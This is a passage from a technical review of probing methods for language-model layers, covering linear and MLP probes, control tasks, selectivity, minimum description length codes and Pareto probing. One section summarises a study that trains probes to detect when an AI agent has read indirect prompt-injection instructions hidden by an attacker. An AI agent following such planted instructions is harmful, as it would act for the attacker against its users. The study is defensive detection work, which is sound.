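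A more direct test would hold some forms out of training, so that a probe learned the label of *walk* and then had to apply it to *walked*. Memorising forms would not help the probe do this. A layer can represent word identity very well and still show low selectivity.

### Three results from one set of activations

Using an MLP instead of a linear probe can also have different effects for different labels, even with the same model, layers and inputs. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* altered one step in Gemma 2 9B's written reasoning, cut the text off there and had the model continue. The model either ignored the error, corrected it openly or followed it to a wrong answer. The study trained linear probes and MLPs with 256 hidden units on all 42 layers to predict which outcome occurred.

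When the probes classified all three outcomes, the MLP scored about 7 points higher than the linear probe across the layers, with a best score of 75.3% at layer 23. Here g is constant, so the curve moves up and keeps its shape. Both probes reached about 80% when detecting only whether the model ignored the error. When detecting whether it followed the error, the MLP was ahead mainly in layers 10 to 30 and reached 86.2% at layer 28. An advantage concentrated in the middle layers makes the middle of the curve stand out more instead of flattening the curve.

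Nonlinearity may not explain all of the constant 7-point gap. The linear probe's training gave the three outcomes equal weight, and the study lists no such weighting for the MLP. About 67% of the examples had the same outcome, so equal weighting would sacrifice some accuracy on the most common outcome and lower the linear curve at every layer. The choice of labels affected accuracy more than the choice of probe did. Replacing labels from a keyword rule with a language model's judgements cut three-outcome accuracy from 99.9% to 75.0% on the same features.

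### More capacity, wider differences

In some studies the more complex probe does worse, and does worse by different amounts at different layers. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained probes to detect whether an AI agent had come across an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads. It tested layers 4, 12, 18 and 24 and reported the range of AUROC on held-out data:

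| Probe | Lowest layer | Highest layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.948 | 0.972 | 0.024 |
| MLP | 0.892 | 0.947 | 0.055 |
| Residual MLP | 0.810 | 0.955 | 0.145 |

A residual MLP probe adds the output of its hidden layers to their input, much as a transformer does. Its scores vary six times as much between layers as the linear probe's, and its highest score on any layer is below the linear probe's average of 0.964.

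Every probe in this comparison was trained with the same learning rate and ten passes through the data, which may suit a linear probe better than a deeper one. The study's conclusion that extra nonlinear capacity does not help in this setting is fair as practical advice for building a detector, but it does not show that layers 4 to 24 differ more than the linear probe's results suggest. Giving the linear probe three adjacent layers at once also lowered its average, to 0.956, and widened its range. Because the larger input includes everything in the smaller one, these changes suggest that the probe had difficulty learning from the training data, not that information was missing.

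Many papers compare the probes only at the best layer. Jiang found that a 256-unit MLP improved on the linear probe by at most 0.75 points at the key layer for each task and model, and took this as evidence that the linear probe misses little nonlinear structure there. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* similarly compares peak scores, and the MLP's accuracy is between 3.8 points lower and 0.7 points higher than the linear probe's. Such a comparison can support a claim about the layer tested, but it gives little evidence about the shape of the curve. An MLP has the least room to improve at the linear probe's best layer, and whether it flattens the curve depends on how much it gains at weak layers, such as the first layer of Jiang's Mamba model.

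### When the curve changes shape

An MLP probe produces a flatter curve than a linear probe when the layers where the linear probe does poorly contain the information in a nonlinear form, and the MLP has enough width and training examples to learn that form. If those layers lack the information, or the linear probe already extracts nearly all of it, the two curves will look much the same. A nearly constant gain across layers is harder to interpret, because the layers could all have a similar amount of nonlinear structure, or the probes could differ in something that affects every layer alike, such as the loss function or the weighting of the labels.

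Replacing a linear probe with an MLP can legitimately make the curve steeper if the MLP extracts extra information at layers where the linear probe already scored well. But where the MLP scores well below the linear probe, the likely causes are overfitting, failed training or too few hidden units. Adding a direct linear path from the activations to the MLP's output removes the last cause, because the MLP can then represent anything the linear probe can. Training from several random starting points would expose most failed runs.

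None of these studies trains MLPs of increasing width at every layer. They show that a linear probe and one particular MLP can produce different curves, but not how gradually a stage fades as capacity grows, or whether its position stays stable over some range of widths.

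## Minimum description length probing

Two layers can give the same probing accuracy even if a probe needs many more examples, or much more precise weights, to reach it on one of them. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed a score that accounts for this difference. The score, called the codelength, is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including any bits used to send the probe. The best layer by this score is the one with the shortest codelength.

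### Sending labels to someone who has the activations

Suppose Alice has a layer's activations x_1, …, x_n and their labels y_1, …, y_n, while Bob has only the activations. If both already have the same trained probe p, Alice can use a code that gives short codewords to the labels the probe considers likely. The labels then take

L = −Σ log2 p(y_i | x_i) bits

This is the probe's cross-entropy loss, added up over the dataset instead of averaged.

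Without a probe, Alice could treat all K possible labels as equally likely and spend log2 K bits on each. Voita and Titov use this uniform code as their reference:

compression = uniform codelength / codelength

Some papers define the compression ratio as the inverse of Voita and Titov's. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, report a ratio of 0.021 for the labels of a set of handwritten digits, which Voita and Titov would report as a compression of about 48.

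But Bob doesn't have the trained probe. If the codelength counted only the labels, a large probe that had memorised every label would appear to send them in almost no bits, so the codelength has to cover the probe too. In the published version of their paper, Voita and Titov present the probe's share of the codelength as a measure of how easily it can extract the labels, a measure Pimentel and colleagues had called for but not formalised. There are two ways to include the probe in the codelength.

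### The variational code

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights and then uses the probe to send the labels. Sending every weight to many decimal places would be wasteful, because most weights can change a little without affecting the predictions. Alice instead describes the weights by a probability distribution β, which has a centre and a spread for each weight. Before seeing the labels, Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α. The codelength is

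L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log2 p_θ(y_i | x_i)]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, is the number of bits needed to encode the weights. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. Training minimises the sum, so a weight is encoded more precisely only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weights.

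If the prior for a weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, describing the weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. Reducing that standard deviation to 0.01 raises the description length to 6.6 bits. A weight that keeps the prior's mean and standard deviation takes 0 bits.

Voita and Titov used a different prior, which favors removing whole units from the probe during training. Their variational code therefore also shows how large a probe each task needs.

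### The online code

In the online code, also called the prequential code, Alice never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's form, its starting weights, the training procedure and a division of the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block of labels with the uniform code. Both then train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same procedure they get the same probe. Alice uses it to encode the second block. Once Bob has decoded this, both train a new probe on the first two blocks, and so on. If t_i is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and θ_i is the probe trained on them, the codelength is

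L_online = t_1 log2 K − Σ_i log2 p_θi(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1) | their activations)

with the sum running over every block after the first. Nobody has to transmit anything in practice. A researcher trains ordinary probes on growing portions of the data and adds up their losses on the blocks that follow.

The ideal version would train a new probe after every label. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the blocks as an approximation that avoids this retraining. Voita and Titov's first block contains 0.1% of the dataset, and each of the ten later blocks roughly doubles the number of labels sent, so each layer needs ten probes.

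In an invented example with 1,000 labels in four classes, the uniform code uses log2 4 = 2 bits per label, or 2,000 bits in total.

| Labels sent | Labels the probe has trained on | Layer A, bits per label | Layer A, total | Layer B, bits per label | Layer B, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | None | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.8 | 180 |
| Next 200 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.2 | 240 |
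| Last 600 | 400 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.5 | 300 |
| All 1,000 | | | **580** | | **920** |

Compression is about 3.4 for layer A and 2.2 for layer B. Probes trained on all 1,000 labels could still be equally accurate on new data. Layer A's code is shorter because its probe needs fewer examples to learn.

The online code has no separate term for the probe, but Voita and Titov estimate one by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data from the total codelength. If that loss were 250 bits for both layers, the estimate would be 330 bits for layer A and 670 for layer B. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret. On a graph of loss against the number of training examples, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

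### Part of speech in ELMo

Voita and Titov revisited Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment on ELMo, using the same text and the same kind of control task, which assigns each word type a random tag. Their main probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective probes in the original study. Sending the 950,028 training labels with a uniform code would take about 5,100 kilobits. The table gives test accuracy in percent and codelength in kilobits, and layer 0 is the embedding layer.

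| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real | Variational code, control | Online code, real | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe predicts the control task's random tags more accurately than the real ones, yet the random tags take more bits to send. Accuracy is lower on the real task because layer 0 contains no context, which the control task doesn't require. The random tags take more bits because the probe has to learn each word's tag separately. Voita and Titov describe the control codes as at least twice as long as the real ones, which is true of layers 1 and 2, but at layer 0 they are 1.6 to 1.7 times as long.

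The variational code also removed most of the probe's units. The original probe had 1,024 inputs and about 2.1 million weights. The last column shows the number of connections between the remaining units, including those to the 45 tags.

| Layer and task | Inputs kept | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Weights, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, real | 406 | 33 | 49 | 17,000 |
| 0, control | 427 | 214 | 137 | 127,000 |
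| 1, real | 664 | 55 | 35 | 40,000 |
| 1, control | 824 | 272 | 260 | 307,000 |
| 2, real | 750 | 75 | 41 | 61,000 |
| 2, control | 815 | 308 | 481 | 421,000 |

The control probes keep about seven times as many weights as the probes for the real tags. This supports the premise of control tasks that random tags require memorisation while real tags follow simpler rules. Probe size alone is a poor guide to the best layer, because layer 0 has the smallest probe for the real tags but the longest code. Without context, the labels take more bits to send.

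### How stable the codelengths are

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50, 100, 250, 500 or 1,000 units. The table shows the range of each score across the ten, with selectivity calculated from their accuracies.

| Score | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real accuracy | 93.5 to 93.7 | 97.5 to 97.8 | 97.0 to 97.3 |
| Selectivity | −3.6 to 1.0 | 5.0 to 15.6 | 7.9 to 22.2 |
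| Variational code, real | 159 to 163 | 82 to 85 | 99 to 103 |
| Variational code, control | 254 to 336 | 468 to 648 | 611 to 875 |
| Online code, real | 163 to 173 | 87 to 96 | 107 to 116 |
| Online code, control | 275 to 438 | 477 to 790 | 696 to 1,016 |

For the real tags, the ranges of codelengths at different layers never overlap under either code, so all ten probes rank layer 1 first. Codelengths for the control task vary much more, and at layer 2 the longest online code is 46% longer than the shortest. Voita and Titov's claim that codelength does not depend on the probe's settings therefore holds for the real task and for the comparison between real and random tags, which came out the same way every time. The same comparison by accuracy was less consistent, since at layer 0 only two of the ten probes were more accurate on the real task than on the control task.

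Accuracy on the real tags also ranked layer 1 first in all ten settings, by 0.2 to 0.7 points, but changing the random seed could reverse the order. With seed 1, accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2, but with seed 0 it was 97.38% and 97.48%. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart across all five seeds that Voita and Titov tried. One likely reason is that the layers differ most when training data is scarce. The online code includes this part of the learning curve, which final accuracy leaves out.

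All ten probes were MLPs trained with the same optimizer and learning rate. The experiment shows that codelength is stable across MLPs of different widths, but it did not include a linear probe, which could rank the layers differently.

### Why codelength and selectivity rank the layers differently

For part of speech, layer 1 has the shortest codelength, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity. With the main probe, selectivity is −2.6 at layer 0, 5.6 at layer 1 and 7.9 at layer 2. The two measures disagree in the same way with all ten probes and both codes, so random variation is an unlikely explanation.

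The codelength of the real tags measures how easily a probe can learn parts of speech from a layer, while Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measures how much better a probe does on parts of speech than on arbitrary labels for words. From layer 1 to layer 2, the variational code grows by 18 kilobits for the real tags and by 142 kilobits for the control tags. Layer 2 therefore scores worse than layer 1 on the codelength of the real tags alone, but better if a researcher subtracts that codelength from the control's.

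Subtracting real codelength from control codelength would give 104 kilobits at layer 0, 385 at layer 1 and 509 at layer 2, so layer 2 would again come first. The two methods therefore conflict because one subtracts the control score, and they would still conflict if both measured bits.

Codelength is more direct evidence than selectivity that parts of speech are easiest to learn from layer 1. It is weaker evidence that layer 1 best represents grammar as distinct from vocabulary. Memorising tags word by word lengthens the code, but by much less if the embeddings already place words that are usually nouns close together. Even layer 0, which has no context, reduces the code from about 5,100 kilobits to 163. Selectivity doesn't show which layer best represents grammar either, because layer 2's lead comes only from its lower control score, and Hewitt and colleagues found layers 1 and 2 almost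 level once the probe also had the word's embedding.

### Seven tasks and an untrained network

The two codes do not always agree with each other. Voita and Titov also tested ELMo on seven tasks from a set by Tenney and colleagues, in which the probe receives one or two marked stretches of a sentence and predicts a label for them. These are the results for the trained model's two upper layers, with the score for layer 1 before the score for layer 2:

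| Task | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kilobits) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 / 97.5 | 209 / 252 | 192 / 216 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 / 85.1 | 603 / 719 | 570 / 680 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | 94.0 / 92.8 | 80 / 94 | 74 / 82 |
| Type of named entity | 95.0 / 95.3 | 27 / 30 | 27 / 26 |
| Semantic role, such as agent | 91.9 / 90.2 | 228 / 272 | 212 / 245 |
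| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9 / 92.2 | 50.3 / 56.8 | 51 / 55 |
| Relation between two things | 75.2 / 77.0 | 8.0 / 8.4 | 8.8 / 8.6 |

Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task holds for the variational code but not for the online code. With the online code, as with accuracy, layer 2 is slightly better for named entities and relations. Both tasks depend more on meaning than on grammar, so they are the ones a researcher would cite to argue that meaning emerges later in the network. Whether the curve supports that argument here depends on the code used, although the differences are small enough to be noise.

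As a baseline, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones. The two random layers had almost identical codelengths on every task, so an untrained network of this kind has a flat curve after the embeddings. For part of speech, the variational code was 483 kilobits at the embedding layer, 273 at the first random layer and 209 at the first trained layer. Randomly mixing in context therefore accounts for 77% of the reduction from the embeddings to the trained layer. The corresponding compression scores are 23.4, 41.4 and 54.0, and random mixing accounts for only 59% of that improvement. The shares differ because compression is a constant divided by codelength, which preserves the ranking of layers but enlarges differences between layers with short codes.

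### More data can change the best layer

The invented example can also show how codelength depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose the researcher collects 2,000 more labels. Layer A's probe has stopped improving and still costs 0.3 bits per label, while layer B's probe now costs only 0.1. The totals become

layer A: 580 + 2,000 × 0.3 = 1,180 bits

layer B: 920 + 2,000 × 0.1 = 1,120 bits

Layer B now has the shorter codelength, although the activations are the same. With enough data, the extra bits spent while the probe is learning become negligible compared with the bits needed to encode the labels, so codelength ranks the layers by their probes' final loss.

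Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, examine this problem using the loss-data curve, which plots a probe's loss on new data against the number of training examples. An ordinary probing score is the height of this curve at one dataset size. Mutual information corresponds to its height with unlimited data and an unlimited probe, and the online codelength is the area under the curve up to the size of the dataset. If the curves for two layers cross, any score that stops at a particular dataset size can rank the layers differently depending on that size.

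One example compares two representations for predicting whether a hidden subset of d bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The first is a copy of the label with some errors, and the second is the raw bits. A probe on the noisy label does well immediately but never improves. A suitable algorithm on the raw bits does badly at first, then predicts perfectly once it has enough examples to work out the subset. The noisy label therefore has a shorter code than the raw bits on a small dataset but a longer one on a large dataset.

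The ranking also changed on ELMo. Whitney and colleagues measured part-of-speech loss and online codelength with 461 and 474,838 examples (lower is better):

| Examples | Score | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | Loss | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 461 | Codelength | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | Loss | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 474,838 | Codelength | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

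A probe trained on 461 examples does best on the embeddings (layer 0), while one trained on 474,838 does best on layer 1. Layer 0's advantage with few examples makes sense if a probe can quickly learn the typical tags of common words but needs more examples to learn how context changes them.

Whitney and colleagues propose two scores that fix the target loss instead of the amount of data. The researcher chooses a loss ε that counts as solving the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of examples with which the probe reaches that loss. Surplus description length adds up the loss above ε while the probe is learning:

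SDL = Σ max(0, loss after i examples − ε)

If the probe hasn't reached the target ε by the end of the data, the sum so far is only a lower bound on the surplus. With 461 examples and ε = 0.1, the method gave only lower bounds for all three ELMo layers, so it did not rank them prematurely. With 474,838 examples, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2, while layer 0 had still not reached the target.

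These scores no longer depend on dataset size once the probe reaches the target, but they do depend on ε. In the extended example, with ε = 0.3, the surplus is 280 bits for layer A and 620 for layer B, so A is better. With ε = 0.2, layer B has a surplus of 720 bits, but layer A never reaches the target and its surplus increases without limit as the dataset grows, so B is better. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting ε to the loss of a large model trained on the raw input. This makes the target attainable, but a layer-by-layer comparison would still need several values of ε to show whether the best layer depends on ε.

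### Blocks, priors and optimizers

The division into blocks also affects the online codelength. If the researcher sent the first 400 labels of the original example at 2 bits each, the totals would be 980 bits for layer A and 1,100 for layer B. The difference between the layers would fall from 340 bits to 120, because the uniform code has the same length for both layers, however quickly each probe learns from the first 400 examples. Codelengths computed with different block divisions are therefore not comparable, even on the same activations.

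A very small first block also weakens the guarantee on the codelength's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on how far an online codelength can be from the value for the best possible probe. The limit is proportional to n/t_1, the size of the dataset divided by the size of the first block. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the dataset, so this ratio is 1,000. The limit is for the worst case, and actual errors may be far smaller. Whitney and colleagues note that on small datasets the codelength can also vary a lot with the order of the examples, so they average over several samples.

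The variational code has no blocks, but it needs a prior. *Pareto Probing* (2020) objects that a researcher can always choose a prior that favours some probes over others. The single-weight example shows how this could change a ranking. Suppose layer A stores a feature at full size, and layer B stores the same feature at a tenth of the size. A probe on layer A needs a weight of 1 with a spread of 0.1, and a probe on layer B needs a weight of 10 with a spread of 1 to make equally precise predictions. These are the costs under two normal priors with mean 0:

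| Standard deviation of the prior | Weight for layer A | Weight for layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 bits | 72.1 bits |
| 10 | 5.9 bits | 3.3 bits |

The first prior favours layer A and the second favours layer B, although both layers contain the same information. Rescaling the activations would remove this particular difference, as it does for weight decay, but any prior gives some weights shorter codes than others.

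Both codes also depend on the training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the online code as a measure of the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. A slow optimizer lengthens the code, possibly more at layers where the activations vary widely in scale. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) tries to improve the estimates with methods from continual learning, in which a network keeps updating as data arrives. If a better training method shortens the code more at one layer than at another, some of the original difference between the layers came from the training.

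### Control tasks in terms of information

Control tasks and codelength both use a probe's loss as evidence about a layer. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, work out what part of that loss comes from the layer. For labels T and activations R,

probe's loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the true probability of each label given the activations, and q is the probe's estimate. The loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information about the labels or because the probe fits the true probabilities well. Zhu and Rudzicz see this as confirming Hewitt and Liang's distinction between what a representation contains and what a probe learns.

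They then subtract the real task's loss from the control task's. Writing c(T) for the control labels, and KL_c and KL for the probe's errors of fit on the control and real tasks, the result is

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) − I(c(T); R) + KL_c − KL + constant

The constant is the difference in entropy between the two sets of labels. Zhu and Rudzicz assume that the control labels are independent of the activations, so I(c(T); R) is zero. The difference in loss would then measure the mutual information between activations and real labels, apart from the constant and any difference in how well the probe fits the two tasks.

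This assumption fails for control tasks that give each word type a fixed label. Voita and Titov's probe predicted 91.9% of the control labels from ELMo's first layer on test text, which would be impossible if the activations contained no information about them. *Probing via Prompting* makes the same objection. If the activations identify every word exactly, they determine its control label too, and the control loss is just KL_c. The subtraction then gives

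control loss − real loss = KL_c − real loss

A change in KL_c from one layer to the next reflects how hard the probe finds it to use word identity.

Zhu and Rudzicz also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' control function, which randomises the activations instead of the labels and measures the change in loss. They trained more than 10,000 probe configurations on multilingual BERT and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation between the two criteria was weak, at 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Correlations between the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion were also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18, and Zhu and Rudzicz conclude from this similarity that the two criteria highly agree. The weak correlations between accuracy and loss versions suggest that switching from one to the other is enough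 to rearrange the ranking of probes, so a curve of selectivity in accuracy and one in bits might not have the same shape.

### Description length in recent studies

Researchers still use the online code, including on models that do not process ordinary text. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study how language models represent gender, arguing that ordinary probing results depend too much on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to test whether models trained on word forms represent phonological features, and reports compression so that languages with different amounts of data can be compared.

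Compression only partly achieves this. In the invented example, layer A's compression is 3.4 with 1,000 labels and 5.1 with 3,000, because the larger dataset spreads the cost of learning over more labels. A language with more data can therefore score higher even if the model represents its sounds no better. Unequal label frequencies also raise compression. If one of two labels applies to 95% of examples, a code that ignores the activations and uses only these frequencies has a compression of about 3.5. Neither effect changes which layer is best within one dataset.

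*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combines the online code with a control task to study Chronos, a time-series model. It updates a single probe as each batch arrives, mixing in older examples, instead of training a new probe for every block. The control task replaces the true labels with labels drawn uniformly at random, which a selective probe should fail to compress.

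This control differs from Voita and Titov's, whose random tags compress well because each word keeps the same tag throughout. If every example gets a fresh random label, no probe, large or small, can be expected to beat the uniform code, because the online code scores each batch before the probe trains on it. Compression well beyond chance would suggest a fault in the experiment, such as the same examples appearing in several batches with the same labels.

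Several of the largest recent layer-by-layer studies report selectivity, such as Li and Subramani's on 25 models and Tikhomirova and Wulff's on ten. Voita and Titov's detailed comparison of codelength with selectivity covers only the three layers of ELMo, a model from 2018. It shows that the two scores can disagree about neighbouring layers, but not how far apart their peaks would be in a model with 32 or more layers.

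## Should a probe be simple or powerful?

Researchers who favour linear probes want to measure how easily a property can be read from a layer, while those who favour powerful probes want to measure how much information about the property the layer contains. The two kinds of probe produce differently shaped curves. Since 2020, researchers have tried in several papers to define ease of reading precisely enough to settle the dispute over which kind to use.

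### The case for linear probes

Alain and Bengio justified linear probes by noting that the last layer of an image classifier is linear, so training pushes the layer before it to make the classes linearly separable. Training puts no such direct pressure on earlier layers, and they describe any linear separability there as a by-product. Their argument is therefore weaker for the middle of a network than for the end. *Pareto Probing* cites a similar objection by Saphra and Lopez, who saw little reason to expect linear separability in representations not trained for it.

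Another argument for simple probes is that they are less likely to learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang developed this argument most fully, but they also acknowledged the case for complex probes, which can find properties that a model encodes nonlinearly. Recent studies still choose linear probes for similar reasons. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* used them partly because a nonlinear probe might solve the task independently.

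On this view, a linear curve that rises at layer 10 supports only the claim that the property becomes easier to read linearly there.

### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is. They treat probing as an estimate of the mutual information between a label T and a vector R. Rearranging Zhu and Rudzicz's formula for a probe's loss gives

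H(T) − probe's loss = I(T; R) − KL(p ‖ q)

The KL term is the probe's error in estimating the true probabilities. It is never negative, so apart from sampling error, the left side is a lower bound on the mutual information for every probe. The probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy because the two are equivalent in information-theoretic terms. They also ask why researchers should penalise memorisation, since people rely on it to learn words.

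They still wanted a baseline, so they proposed control functions. A control function c takes a contextual vector and returns something less informative. Theirs identify the word type and return a fixed vector for it, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. One control used fastText vectors, and the other used a separate vector for each word type, trained along with the probe. The table gives the uncertainty in bits for three of the languages:

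| Task | Language | Without any vector | With BERT | With fastText | With one trained vector per word | Gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| | Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 |
| | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 |
| Type of grammatical dependency | English | 4.48 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| | Korean | 4.17 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.50 | 0.36 |
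| | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.01 | 0.05 |

For part of speech, BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For dependency types it beat fastText in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech labelling is not a very informative probing task, because the word alone largely determines the label.

The two controls show that even these estimates are far from true mutual information. Both identify the word and neither contains context, so in theory they hold the same information about its part of speech. Yet their estimates in English differ by 0.25 bits, more than the 0.16 bits that BERT gains over fastText. A likely reason is that fastText gives similar words similar vectors, so a probe can generalise from one word to another.

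The choice of baseline matters for current models too. Garg re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models against a baseline computed from the input text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

### What a difference between layers can mean

BERT's vectors hold the same information about a label as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues therefore concluded that, under their own definition, the gain with perfect probes would be the information the sentence adds to the word alone. That amount depends on the language and would be the same for any model that preserves the sentence.

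It would also be the same at every layer above the embeddings. For two of these layers, i and j, the mutual information therefore cancels out:

score at j − score at i = KL_i − KL_j

The difference between the two probes' results shows only that one probe came closer to the true probabilities than the other. On a strict mutual-information view, any stage that appears above the embeddings reflects a difference in estimation error.

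Powerful probes can still test some claims about stages. Because every score is a lower bound on the information in a layer, a good result from an MLP at layer 5 refutes the claim that the information first appears at layer 10. A poor result at layer 5 is much weaker evidence, since a better probe might succeed.

In a later paper, Pimentel and colleagues divided the loss in a way that clarifies what the two sides disagree about:

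test loss = H(T|R) + expressivity gap + training gap + measurement error

The expressivity gap is the extra loss of the best probe in the chosen family compared with an ideal probe. The training gap is the extra loss of the trained probe compared with the best in its family. The measurement error comes from the limited test set and should be close to zero if the set is large.

H(T|R) is constant above the embeddings, so the curve's shape there must come from the other terms. Researchers who use linear probes are interested in the expressivity gap and can usually keep the training gap small. A very powerful probe removes most of the expressivity gap, which leaves mainly the training gap. Pimentel and colleagues warn that results from a probe as large as BERT may be vacuous for this reason. Such a probe's curve could reflect the optimiser and the dataset more than the layers.

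This favors linear probes for comparing layers, but it doesn't explain why the probe family should be linear. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) measures usable information layer by layer in Llama models, but this method still requires choosing a probe family.

### Reporting every level of complexity

*Pareto Probing* plots accuracy against complexity for many probes instead of choosing one. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate, and the optimal probes form the Pareto frontier. The area under the frontier, called the Pareto hypervolume, summarises it in one number, but the paper advises against reporting that number without the frontier itself.

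The result depends on how complexity is defined, and the paper tries four measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Rank | How many independent combinations of activations a linear probe uses |
| Nuclear norm | The sum of the singular values of a linear probe's weight matrix, a measure of its overall size |
| Label-shuffled accuracy | How well the probe fits its training data after the labels are shuffled |
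| Fully shuffled accuracy | The same, with the order of the words shuffled too |

Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control task, the shuffled measures reassign labels at random among word tokens, so the same word can have different labels, and they use accuracy on the training set. They therefore measure pure memorisation, and a probe does not score higher for recognising a word again in new text.

With linear probes and the nuclear norm as the measure of complexity, BERT did surprisingly badly on part of speech. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and the trained word vectors gave higher accuracy at every level of complexity. In English, the trained word vectors were best for simple probes and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, was best for complex ones. Part of the trained word vectors' advantage may be an artefact, because they were trained together with the probe and the nuclear norm counts only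 the probe's weights. fastText's vectors were fixed, so this can't explain its success.

When the paper plotted MLPs by how well they memorised shuffled labels, the frontiers for simple tasks were nearly flat, meaning that probes with little capacity did about as well as those with a lot. A dictionary of labels from the training set gave the correct part of speech 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the language. The paper concluded that researchers need harder tasks, and it tested full dependency parsing, in which a probe has to reconstruct the whole syntax tree. On this task, BERT's hypervolume in English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

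These experiments compare whole models, but the method would also work for comparing layers. If layer 20 had a higher frontier than layer 5 at every level of complexity, its advantage would not depend on the choice of probe. If the two frontiers met at high complexity, we could conclude only that simple probes do better at layer 20. The shuffled measures would need some care, because the same probe may memorise more easily from one layer than from another and so appear at different points on the complexity axis.

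### A learner with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, objected that defining ease by the form of the probe is arbitrary. They proposed limiting what the probe knows about the task instead. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the information that a learner can extract after training on a particular dataset d_N of N examples:

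I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms are average losses on the true data distribution, one for the learner's predictions without the vector and the other for its predictions with it. θ stands for the learner's beliefs about the right weights. With unlimited data, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information if the learner can represent the true probabilities, and usable information if it can't.

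With limited data, the measure need not obey the data processing inequality. A layer can therefore add information for this learner by making the label easier to learn. Information can also be negative. Suppose a learner has to predict one fair coin toss from another, and starts with the mistaken belief that the coins match two times in three. Without the other toss, its loss is 1 bit. With it, the loss is

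−½ log2(2/3) − ½ log2(1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits

so the other toss provides −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect in real models. With little training data, English dependency types were harder to predict with vectors from BERT and its relatives than with no vector at all, while fastText vectors helped. They attribute this to overfitting, since the contextual vectors have many dimensions and the learner had only a weak prior. For predicting part of speech, vectors assigned to words at random were at first much less useful than fastText vectors, but slowly approached them as the data grew. This would be expected if both contain the same information and differ in how quickly a probe can learn to use it.

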